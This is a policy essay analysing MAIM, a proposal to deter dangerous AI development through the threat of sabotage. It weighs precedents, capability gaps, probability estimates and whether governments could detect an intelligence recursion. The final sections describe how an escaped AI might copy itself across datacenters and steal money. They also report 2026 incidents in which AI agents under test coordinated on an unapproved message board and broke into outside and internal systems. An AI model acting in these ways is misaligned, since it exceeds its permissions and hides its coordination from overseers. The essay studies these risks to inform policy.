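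Cyberattacks are the least escalatory of the stronger options, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that very damaging ones have been rare, even in wars involving states with leading cyber capabilities. They expect AI projects to become harder to attack as governments take more interest in them and AI systems help fix software flaws. They also note that better algorithms and chips don't depend on any particular datacenter. As these improve, a developer may eventually be able to build AI more capable than today's best without a giant facility. They therefore expect deterrence to slow AI for a while, but find it implausible that it could halt AI permanently.

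The usual precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges Iran was using to refine uranium at its Natanz plant. MIRI says the worm probably damaged 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported a matching estimate from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, of about 1,000 centrifuges out of 9,000.

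The 11 percent figure is uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred the damage from Iran's replacement of about 1,000 centrifuges. This type of centrifuge often broke anyway, but the losses were higher than they expected, and they wrote that Stuxnet could have been the cause. David Albright also said in The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz* that the limited number seemed to indicate an attack meant to be subtle. Attackers who cared less about concealment might have destroyed more than 11 percent.

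The aftermath of the attack is more informative about deterrence than the percentage. The think tank's 2011 report, which Iran Times quotes, found that Iran shut down many groups of centrifuges for months, and that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge program at Natanz and helped slow its expansion. Yet Stuxnet did not stop or even delay the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. A similar attack on an AI project might delay construction of new datacenters while the project kept training models in its existing ones.

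Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis, have had similar results. Abecassis reports for MIRI that in two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both slowed down but kept going. He had not yet come across a game in which unrestricted espionage, cyberwarfare or even military strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is limited. The outcomes also depend on what the players and organizers assume sabotage can do, so they are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what would happen.

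This evidence doesn't give a value for s, but it fits a high chance of delaying a project much better than a 90 percent chance of stopping one for good. Delay alone is a poor deterrent. If a finished project is worth 80 to the builder and a year's delay reduces that value by 10, the builder still expects to gain 70 even when the sabotage succeeds. Delay deters more if the rival can use the year to catch up, because the builder may then no longer gain the advantage it was racing for.

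### What delay and signaling are worth

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence and a rival pursued it regardless of the consequences. Early interventions would still serve as warnings. Tying the most severe threats to an intelligence recursion would make that route more dangerous for the rival and so encourage it to choose a less risky one. Even if nobody attacked its project, the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting it, which would leave less for research.

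Their point about safer routes is the most interesting because it does not require the threat to outweigh the whole value of superintelligence. A builder that would never abandon its program might still keep more human researchers involved if that made an attack less likely. The threat then has to outweigh only the advantage of the faster method. But the deterring state must be able to tell the two methods apart from outside, so monitoring is still a problem.

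Hendrycks and Khoja add that, in practice, they don't believe a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a robust response. They may be right, but this is a prediction about government behavior, and the usefulness of delay does not make it more likely to be true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more limited case. They think temporary deterrence deserves further scrutiny because people could use the time to develop technical and social protections. They think it would matter most if a catastrophe or a decisive foreign lead seemed imminent.

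The last benefit Hendrycks and Khoja claim is that other states can learn a rival's intentions. If the rival protects its project against sabotage and rejects both transparency and negotiation, they will have ample confirmation that it is belligerent. The refusal to negotiate or accept inspection would be stronger evidence than the protection, from which they could infer little on its own. Mazarr, for example, recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its own AI infrastructure so that nobody can disable it in a first strike. A Chinese analyst would see much the same preparations whether Washington was planning a bid for dominance or trying to protect itself from one.

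## Preventing one state from gaining a monopoly of power

Sabotage deterrence has its clearest target when the danger is a monopoly of power, because the deterring state can threaten a particular government that has chosen to seek dominance and could change its mind. A serious attempt at superintelligence currently needs enormous datacenters, which satellites can photograph and saboteurs can attack. The deterring state would also be a victim if the attempt succeeded, so its rival has reason to believe that it cares about stopping it. The rival may still decide that the prize is worth the risk.

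### The case against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues make the argument with an American example, based on the congressional commission's call for a new Manhattan Project. In it, the government uses the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national security, to send AI chips to a compound in the desert. Top researchers work there on a superintelligence, with the stated goal of a monopoly of power.

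China could see the compound by satellite and attack it before the work was finished. A large fraction of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, which would make the project harder to keep secret from Beijing. Hendrycks and colleagues think the plan's supporters assume that China would not try to prevent either its own permanent subordination or a serious risk of extinction.

Moving the project underground would not help much, in their view. Building underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary datacenter and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. If the project later needed ten times as many chips, enlarging the site would be prohibitively difficult. A rival could also sabotage the site during the years of construction, or threaten something else the United States values.

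Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways the project could turn out. In one that involves no sabotage, the United States pulls ahead of China and keeps control of an intelligence recursion, but the recursion produces neither a superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. The bid for dominance has then harmed the United States diplomatically without making it dominant. They consider extreme escalation the typical outcome of such a project and human extinction the worst.

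This is a good case against a government project with dominance as its announced purpose, but it is weaker against the development that is actually happening. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. A Chinese official who sees an American company building another datacenter can't tell from the building whether the company wants to sell more subscriptions or help its government dominate China. Delaney points out that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI, so treating the United States as a single decision-maker is a simplification. He expects the government to become more involved if China starts sabotaging projects, but that involvement would come only after the sabotage had begun.

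The historical precedents are also less encouraging than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. These cases are evidence that fear of a rising rival makes people consider extreme measures. But neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both built large nuclear arsenals.

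### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage that a state might gain from AI. With "subnuclear dominance", it could subdue its adversaries in many kinds of conflict but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. They suggest that much better drones might confer this advantage, for example, or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", the state could also neutralize nuclear arsenals, and its rivals' fate would depend on its wishes. They compare this with the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs, because a superintelligence would provide the first military invention and speed up every later one.

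The distinction matters because a nuclear-armed state might be able to tolerate the first kind of advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of the United States'. It would be nearly helpless against a determined great power if it had neither nuclear weapons nor another great power's protection. Its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, despite a large American lead in tanks, soldiers and warheads.

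Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, and it will be willing to bid very high when its survival is at stake. On this view, superior AI would give a country only limited power to coerce China or the United States on anything vital to them.

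He accepts that AI could help a state seize less vital territory or defeat an opponent without nuclear weapons. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Subnuclear dominance might therefore be a disaster for Taiwan without endangering the survival of the United States.

A strategic monopoly would require either a first strike that destroyed an enemy's whole nuclear force or a nearly perfect defense. Fearon doubts that AI could reliably provide either. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could station theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. If AI made missile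 defense work, rivals could smuggle small nuclear devices into the defended country, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

These arguments make a monopoly look less likely, but they don't remove the motive for sabotage. Countermeasures take time, and Fearon acknowledges that rushing to restore a threatened arsenal could itself be dangerous. Governments may also disagree with him, and Karl Mueller warns in another chapter of the same collection that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack. If Fearon is right, governments that know it have less reason to race for superintelligence or to sabotage anyone who does, but governments that don't know it may risk a war to prevent an impossible monopoly.

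### Why the capability gap matters

Wildeford and Delaney raised a similar doubt, and two more, in their joint article on MAIM. They questioned whether any state would gain a large lead, because AI had advanced at a manageable pace between 2022 and 2025 and China was only about six months behind. They also thought China could probably steal an American superintelligence by copying its model weights. Finally, they argued that even a rival without superintelligence could harden its nuclear forces against AI-enabled attacks and keep the ability to retaliate.

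A defender of the MAIM paper, replying below Wildeford's article, denied that this contradicts the paper. The defender argued that a state is endangered by the capability gap, meaning how far a rival's AI is ahead of its own, rather than by the absolute capability of the rival's AI. If everyone could be confident that the gap between the United States and China would stay small all the way to superintelligence, neither would have much reason to sabotage the other. Delaney agrees in his later review that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme.

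The reply is correct, so two countries with superintelligences of similar ability might be in less danger from each other than two countries with much weaker but very unequal AI. Anything that narrows the gap in ability also reduces the danger of monopoly, including theft, which the defender was willing to count as a kind of sabotage.

The defender's main point, however, was that a lead of a few months can mean a large lead in capability. Suppose the follower is six months behind and both countries are advancing at the same ordinary pace, so the leader is ahead by half a year of research. The leader then automates its research and speeds it up tenfold, the figure Hendrycks and colleagues use for a recursion that fits a decade of AI development into a year. Six months later, the follower reaches the point where the leader began automating, but the leader has since made five years' worth of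 ordinary progress, so the capability gap is ten times as large even though the follower is still six months behind.

Hendrycks and Khoja give this answer to Wildeford and Delaney, and point out that AI companies expect something similar. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI has discussed doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can't base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. How soon such an acceleration might begin is uncertain. In an interview with Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Denain, of the research organization Epoch AI, said that the companies' published evidence was not very strong.

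Even a tenfold acceleration would not guarantee the leader a lasting advantage. In the example, the follower can automate its own research after six months. If it gains the same speed and progress eventually levels off, it will catch up about six months after the leader reaches the plateau. The leader therefore has a limited time to turn better AI into a more permanent advantage. Fearon's chapter gives reasons to think this would be hard. A state with a new weapon has to build factories to produce it and train an army to use it, and each step involves thousands of small decisions that people disagree about.

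Software is the most likely exception because it doesn't have to be manufactured. Delaney suggests that a state with a large enough lead could use its AI to interfere with its adversaries' AI development, then build up an economic and eventually a military advantage. If so, sabotaging the follower may be the quickest way to make a lead permanent. A follower that expects this has good reason to act early, while the gap is small and its own cyberattacks still have a reasonable chance of working.

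### One estimate of the odds

In December 2025, Delaney reviewed the arguments over MAIM and reduced its prediction to three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the state that threatens sabotage. He gave each premise a rough probability, assuming for the second and third that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. | About 70% | Many influential people in China doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence. |
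| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. | About 60% | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up without sabotage. |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war. | About 60% | Giving way could look weak, and American leaders may think China is bluffing. |

Delaney uses "near-total disempowerment" to mean that the Chinese Communist Party has lost power entirely or that China is no longer a great power. The sabotage in the second premise could range from cyberattacks to assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and even nuclear detonations high above the United States, though the milder methods are much more likely. On the third premise, he argues that the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return.

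Multiplying the three figures gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. Delaney describes this as the chance that the dynamics of sabotage slow AI development by at least six months, but his second premise already includes a six-month delay. Multiplying only the first two figures gives a 42 percent chance that China fears disempowerment and causes such a delay. The 25 percent figure is the chance that both happen and the United States then backs down. This lower figure is the better measure of whether MAIM works as its proponents hope, since a country that suffers a delay and keeps racing has not been restrained.

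These probabilities are all one analyst's judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. Making each premise ten percentage points more likely would raise the result to 39 percent, and making each ten points less likely would lower it to 15 percent. The calculation also leaves out other states that might intervene. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

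### How far behind China is in late 2026

Estimates of the present gap vary. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for models with downloadable weights, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A Mozilla report put Chinese models with downloadable weights only four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in October that the difference in performance had fallen to a record low of around 3 percent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

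By December the gap looked much larger on at least one ranking. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the entrepreneur Qi (祁, 2026) discusses the latest index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis revised its tests in late October to include more software engineering, scientific research and difficult reasoning. Qi considers the new tests fairer, because long and difficult tasks now matter more than knowledge questions. He suspects that AI's growing role in improving AI may be reopening the gap.

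The choice of test probably explains much of the disagreement. Two models can score nearly the same on easy questions and very differently on hard ones. Chris McGuire recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that Moonshot compared its earlier Kimi K3 with the best American models, including Claude Fable. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. For a government worried about military dominance, hacking ability is more relevant than an average score across many subjects.

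The gap also depends partly on how much Chinese developers learn from American models. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is a standard technique, but it becomes contentious when a company uses deception to get those outputs from a competitor. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, collects Anthropic's allegations that four Chinese firms obtained at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, by Anthropic's own count. SCSP also recognizes that Chinese developers have made real engineering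 gains, and says that test scores alone can't separate these from the effects of distillation.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and ones that come from the United States, for instance through distillation or smuggled chips. They use this division to assess whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down, but it also matters for forecasting a monopoly. If an American company kept its best models secret and used them only for its own research, Chinese developers could no longer distill them, just as the company's progress was speeding up. A gap of a few months between public models could then widen faster than past trends suggest.

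New US export controls could also give China more reason for sabotage. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in datacenters that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using such datacenters outside China to access chips they couldn't import. Ahmed writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A nine-month gap is not dominance, but if Delaney is right that Russia's inability to compete gives it more reason for sabotage, making China less able to compete should have a similar effect.

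### Coups, duopoly and weaker states

MAIM would not prevent every dangerous concentration of power, even if it worked perfectly between the United States and China. A president, general or company chief might use AI to seize power at home. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, describes how such a person could create a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them. Fearon's chapter cites the paper's warning that these loyalties could be hard to detect and that the systems might control armies of robots and drones. A would-be dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order, and loyal AI systems would remove much of that obstacle.

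Foreign sabotage is badly suited to stopping a coup carried out with AI. The plotters need an advantage only over their fellow citizens, not over other countries, and AI well short of superintelligence might provide it. A rival government may not notice the plot, and might even welcome the result if it weakened an enemy or brought a friendlier ruler to power.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that AI-driven surveillance could create an unshakable totalitarian regime, but they raise this as a consequence of one state's strategic monopoly. Their most relevant proposal for sharing power within a country, made in their discussion of automation, is to give each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could activate the portion or lease it to others. Citizens could then withhold computing power as workers can now withhold their labor. However, a government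 with a loyal robot army might take the keys back.

MAIM could also leave the world with two dominant powers instead of one. Delaney describes success as the United States and China slowly increasing their AI capabilities together under continued threat of sabotage. Each would prevent the other from gaining a monopoly, but neither would have much reason to stop their shared lead over other countries from growing. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a "multipolar regime with responsible states", which seems to include more countries. The threat of sabotage alone can't produce such a regime, because a country without a strong intelligence service or cyber force can't make that threat.

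Such countries would still get some protection. If China stops the United States from building a superintelligence that could dominate the world, Brazil is safer too. But that protection would depend on China, which would be acting for its own reasons and could give it up in a deal that satisfied only itself and the United States. States without nuclear weapons are particularly exposed, because an AI advantage that left the Chinese and American nuclear deterrents intact could still be enough to conquer or coerce them.

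### Preserving today's balance of power

Wildeford and Delaney object that accepting MAIM would lock in the current balance of power. They think the United States may not want to give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. An American who regards the Chinese government as a serious threat to freedom could reasonably see giving up that chance as a large sacrifice.

Under MAIM, states would give up only the chance of a sudden leap to dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to keep competing through chip manufacturing, drones and economic growth, so the balance of power could still shift. They also see the standoff as temporary, and hope that growing prosperity will ease tensions enough for a joint project.

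Delaney adds that the United States could achieve most of its aims while China remained a great power. Even with a decisive advantage, it might lose more than it gained by disempowering China, because a confrontation would use up resources and sacrifice trade. A dominant United States also might not remain liberal, since whoever controlled the superintelligence would face few checks at home or abroad.

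To decide whether MAIM is preferable to an American race, Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that sabotage has set off, a future that the United States and China share after a joint slowdown, and a future that the United States dominates. The last two are worth having only if people solve alignment. If a catastrophic war and a failure of alignment both count as zero, MAIM is the better choice when

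(1 − w) × b × S > a × U.

Here w is the chance that sabotage leads to catastrophic war, b is the chance of solving alignment after a slowdown, and a is the chance of solving it in a race. S is the value of the shared future and U is the value of the American-dominated one. If, for illustration, w is 0.1, b is 0.7 and a is 0.5, the shared future needs to be worth only about 79 percent as much as the American-dominated one. Somebody who moderately prefers American leadership should then still accept MAIM. If a slowdown did not improve the chance of solving alignment, so that b was also 0.5, the shared future would have to be about 11 percent better, and the same person should reject MAIM.

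## Preventing loss of control over a misaligned superintelligence

Sabotage deterrence can't work on loss of control in the way it might work on a bid for dominance, because no government wants to lose control of its own AI. A threat can influence only what people choose, so it has to be aimed at the decision to run the risk. Speeding laws work the same way, since police can fine drivers for choosing to drive too fast whether or not they crash.

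The MAIM proposal aims to deter an intelligence recursion, in which AIs design their own successors. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human, which its developers then copy 10,000 times. With each generation, people have less time to check what has changed. Engineers have only moderately dependable methods for controlling today's models, and they can't test the later stages of a recursion without risking the loss of control they want to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start a recursion at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards, but they give no probability.

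They still expect governments to be tempted to take the risk. During the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the view that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of their AI rather than fall behind. The Manhattan Project's standard was much stricter. After Germany's defeat, its scientists worried that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. The scientists calculated that the chance was lower than that, so the test went ahead. A 10 percent risk would be about 33,000 times Compton's limit.

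Nobody can yet calculate the risk of losing control during an intelligence recursion, as the Manhattan Project physicists could for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. A government could therefore sincerely adopt Compton's limit and be unable to tell whether it was keeping to it.

MAIM is meant to add the danger of sabotage to the builder's calculation. Officials who dismiss a 10 percent chance of losing control might take the threat of sabotage by a foreign intelligence service more seriously. Whether they would depends first on what the foreign government believes.

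### Whether governments believe in the danger

Hendrycks and colleagues write that, without coordination, a state's decision to start a recursion depends on how likely it thinks a loss of control is. A rival's decision to stop one also depends on its own estimate of that risk, so a rival that doubts the danger won't threaten sabotage to prevent it.

For the threat of sabotage to be useful, the rival must also be alarmed about loss of control while the builder is not. A builder that shares the alarm should hold back without any threat. Both governments can read much the same research on AI safety, but they could still disagree, because a government that hopes to win a race has a motive to believe the reassuring experts.

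Hendrycks and Khoja respond to critics who doubt that governments have this much foresight. They point out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects, and that military hackers prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. They add that many American national security analysts already know the arguments about superintelligence, and that it would be safest to assume Chinese analysts do too. Attitudes can also change, as they did toward mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

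This is a good argument that great powers will have the means of sabotage ready, but a weaker one that a leader would use them against a nuclear-armed rival because of a theory about AI. Analysts who know the case for MAIM may also accept only the half about foreign dominance, which resembles dangers they have studied throughout their careers.

Some evidence suggests that official concern has been low. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary published in 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues judge that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to halt AI development. They also collect estimates from people who are worried. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI better than humans at every task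 would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe in the same year. Dario Amodei has said 10 to 25 percent.

Those figures cover AI in general, and a hurried recursion would presumably be more dangerous. They are still a rough guide to what a government might believe if it listened to concerned experts but did not accept "highly likely".

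### When rivals are level

A belief in that range might not be enough to make a government act, because the usual argument for sabotage combines the fear of lost control with the fear of foreign dominance, and the latter can provide most of the motive. The invented numbers from the earlier example of a sabotage threat help separate the two. In that example, the rival suffers harm of 60 if the builder finishes a superintelligence and keeps control of it, and 100 if the builder loses control. Sabotage works half the time and itself causes the rival harm of 20.

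Now suppose that the two countries are level, so that the rival would soon have a superintelligence of its own. The harm from a controlled foreign superintelligence might then fall from 60 to 5. If the chance of losing control is still 10 percent, the value of sabotage to the rival is

0.5 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100) = 7.25.

That is well below the cost of 20, so the rival leaves the project alone, even though the danger that the AI will escape has not changed.

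| Chance that the builder loses control | Value of sabotage if the builder is far ahead | Value of sabotage if the two are level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 7.25 |
| 25% | 35 | 14.4 |
| 37% | 37.4 | 20.1 |
| 50% | 40 | 26.3 |

When the builder is far ahead, the value of sabotage is above 20 in every row of the table. When the builder and its rival are level, the rival acts only if the chance of losing control is above about 37 percent. Amodei's highest figure is below that threshold, so a government that accepted it would still do nothing.

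Two evenly matched rivals might therefore each start a recursion without sabotaging the other's. If each ran an independent 10 percent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of gamble by several powers "global Russian roulette". MAIM restrains the rivals only if each fears the other's loss of control enough to threaten sabotage. Fear of the other's dominance no longer adds to that pressure.

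The result depends on the numbers, which could reasonably be changed. One could object that human extinction is much worse than 100 if foreign dominance is 60. With the risk at 10 percent, the harm from a loss of control would have to exceed 355 before sabotage between level rivals was worthwhile, which is nearly six times the 60 assigned to dominance. Many people would accept that ratio, but the argument is about governments that think "Better dead than Red", and they would not. Sabotage might also do less harm than assumed. Covert interference would be worth trying between level rivals if its harm were below 7.25, though the least harmful methods are also the least likely to stop a project.

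The assumed risk of losing control matters most. If "highly likely" means 70 percent, sabotage is worth about 36 to a level rival, so the rival should carry it out. The case for using MAIM to prevent loss of control is therefore strong for governments that agree with its proponents about the danger, and weak for governments that share the more moderate views of other worried experts.

The example is no more encouraging about the builder, because the threat of sabotage makes it only slightly more cautious. With the original values, success is worth 100 to the builder and a loss of control is worth −100. Without a threat of sabotage, the builder stops once it thinks the chance of losing control is above 50 percent. The threat lowers that limit only to 45 percent, which is 150,000 times Compton's limit.

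Being level with its rivals can also make a builder more cautious because it has less to win. If success were worth only 30 to the builder, it would stop without being threatened once it put the risk above about 23 percent. In that case, the smaller prize does more for safety than the threat does.

### Whether anyone could see a recursion begin

Even a government that was sufficiently afraid of losing control would have to notice that a rival was using AI to develop better AI. 2026 provided a rough test of whether outsiders could detect this, because AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading companies and outsiders tried to measure how much difference it made.

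The most thorough attempt to measure how much AI is speeding up AI development came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic. The team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models and figures on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

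The estimate is rough. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. The public also can't see most of the evidence behind it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers.

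In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR was able to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The episode illustrates how hard it would be to tell when an intelligence recursion had begun, although a doubling of the pace is not itself one, since people still direct the work.

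Anthropic and its evaluators also gave different accounts of when the company reached the warning threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

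Google DeepMind's public statements were harder still to interpret. In October the company reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It said about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said AI's role in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, since AI can help a great deal without raising the pace of progress above its trend. A Chinese analyst advising on sabotage would still want to know which statement to rely on.

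Defenders of MAIM could reply that governments don't depend on press statements. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one undisclosed flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and a spy might read what Anthropic redacted. The broad conclusion was also public, since AP (2026) reported the twofold acceleration on the day METR published it.

The data is also hard to interpret. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it. A foreign service that stole the same files would face the same uncertainty, without Anthropic's staff to explain them. Studying public models is not an adequate substitute. Mowshowitz quotes Wildeford's observation that the acceleration appears only if one counts the models companies keep for internal use. Kinniment,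 Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Full automation of AI research may also be the wrong red line. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated. If that happened, a project could become dangerous while a few human researchers were still involved, and its government could truthfully say that the project had not crossed MAIM's red line.

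### How much time a rival would have

Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with Abecassis about speed less than their description of him suggests. They describe him as fearing a recursion that takes days to weeks, but his essay for MIRI gives no figure. The later draft treaty he co-authored refers to AI systems producing a substantially superhuman AI within "months or a few years", close to the months to years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

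Months could be enough to damage a datacenter, but the rival also has to collect evidence, decide that the evidence is good enough, warn the builder, and then move up the escalation ladder. Research continues in the meantime, and if it runs at ten times the normal pace, a government that takes two months to decide allows the equivalent of 20 months of ordinary progress.

Late sabotage is also harder. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to stop a dangerous system before anyone has trained it. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips, so governments would have to watch only a limited number of places to prevent it. Once a dangerous model exists, they would also have to control where people run it, which requires much more intrusive measures. A model that can automate AI research could also find more efficient methods that make up for the chips saboteurs had destroyed.

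Governments have not yet agreed what would count as a recursion, let alone what they would do about one, and they may not have much time left to decide. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude, Anthropic's model, leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Extrapolations of this kind can easily be wrong by years.

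### After an escape

If the builder loses control, deterrence has failed and sabotage may no longer be of much use. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an escaped AI might copy itself into scattered datacenters and steal money to pay for larger projects. They warn that there might be "no wrestling back control" after a single powerful system got out. MAIM's methods are designed for a project at a known location. Saboteurs can overheat one datacenter or corrupt one training run, but they would have no single project to disable if copies of the AI were running on rented and stolen computers around the world.

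The threat of sabotage also could not make the builder stop the AI, because the builder would no longer control it, and the AI itself might not care about the threat. Other countries' hackers could still help to find and delete the AI's copies, but that would be emergency cooperation with the builder, which a government would be badly placed to offer if it had just attacked the builder's datacenters.

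Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as one way to make MAIM more stable. If several governments could shut down a project together, they might react faster than saboteurs. However, the governments would have to install the switches before an AI escaped, and the switches would work only on chips that had them.

Incidents in the summer of 2026 made this problem less hypothetical. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, and Anthropic and Meta said in the following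 weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

These incidents fell well short of a permanent loss of control. OpenAI traced what its agents had done and published a technical report about it. The incidents still show that AI agents can work together outside their test environment for days, and that more than one leading company has had trouble containing its models.

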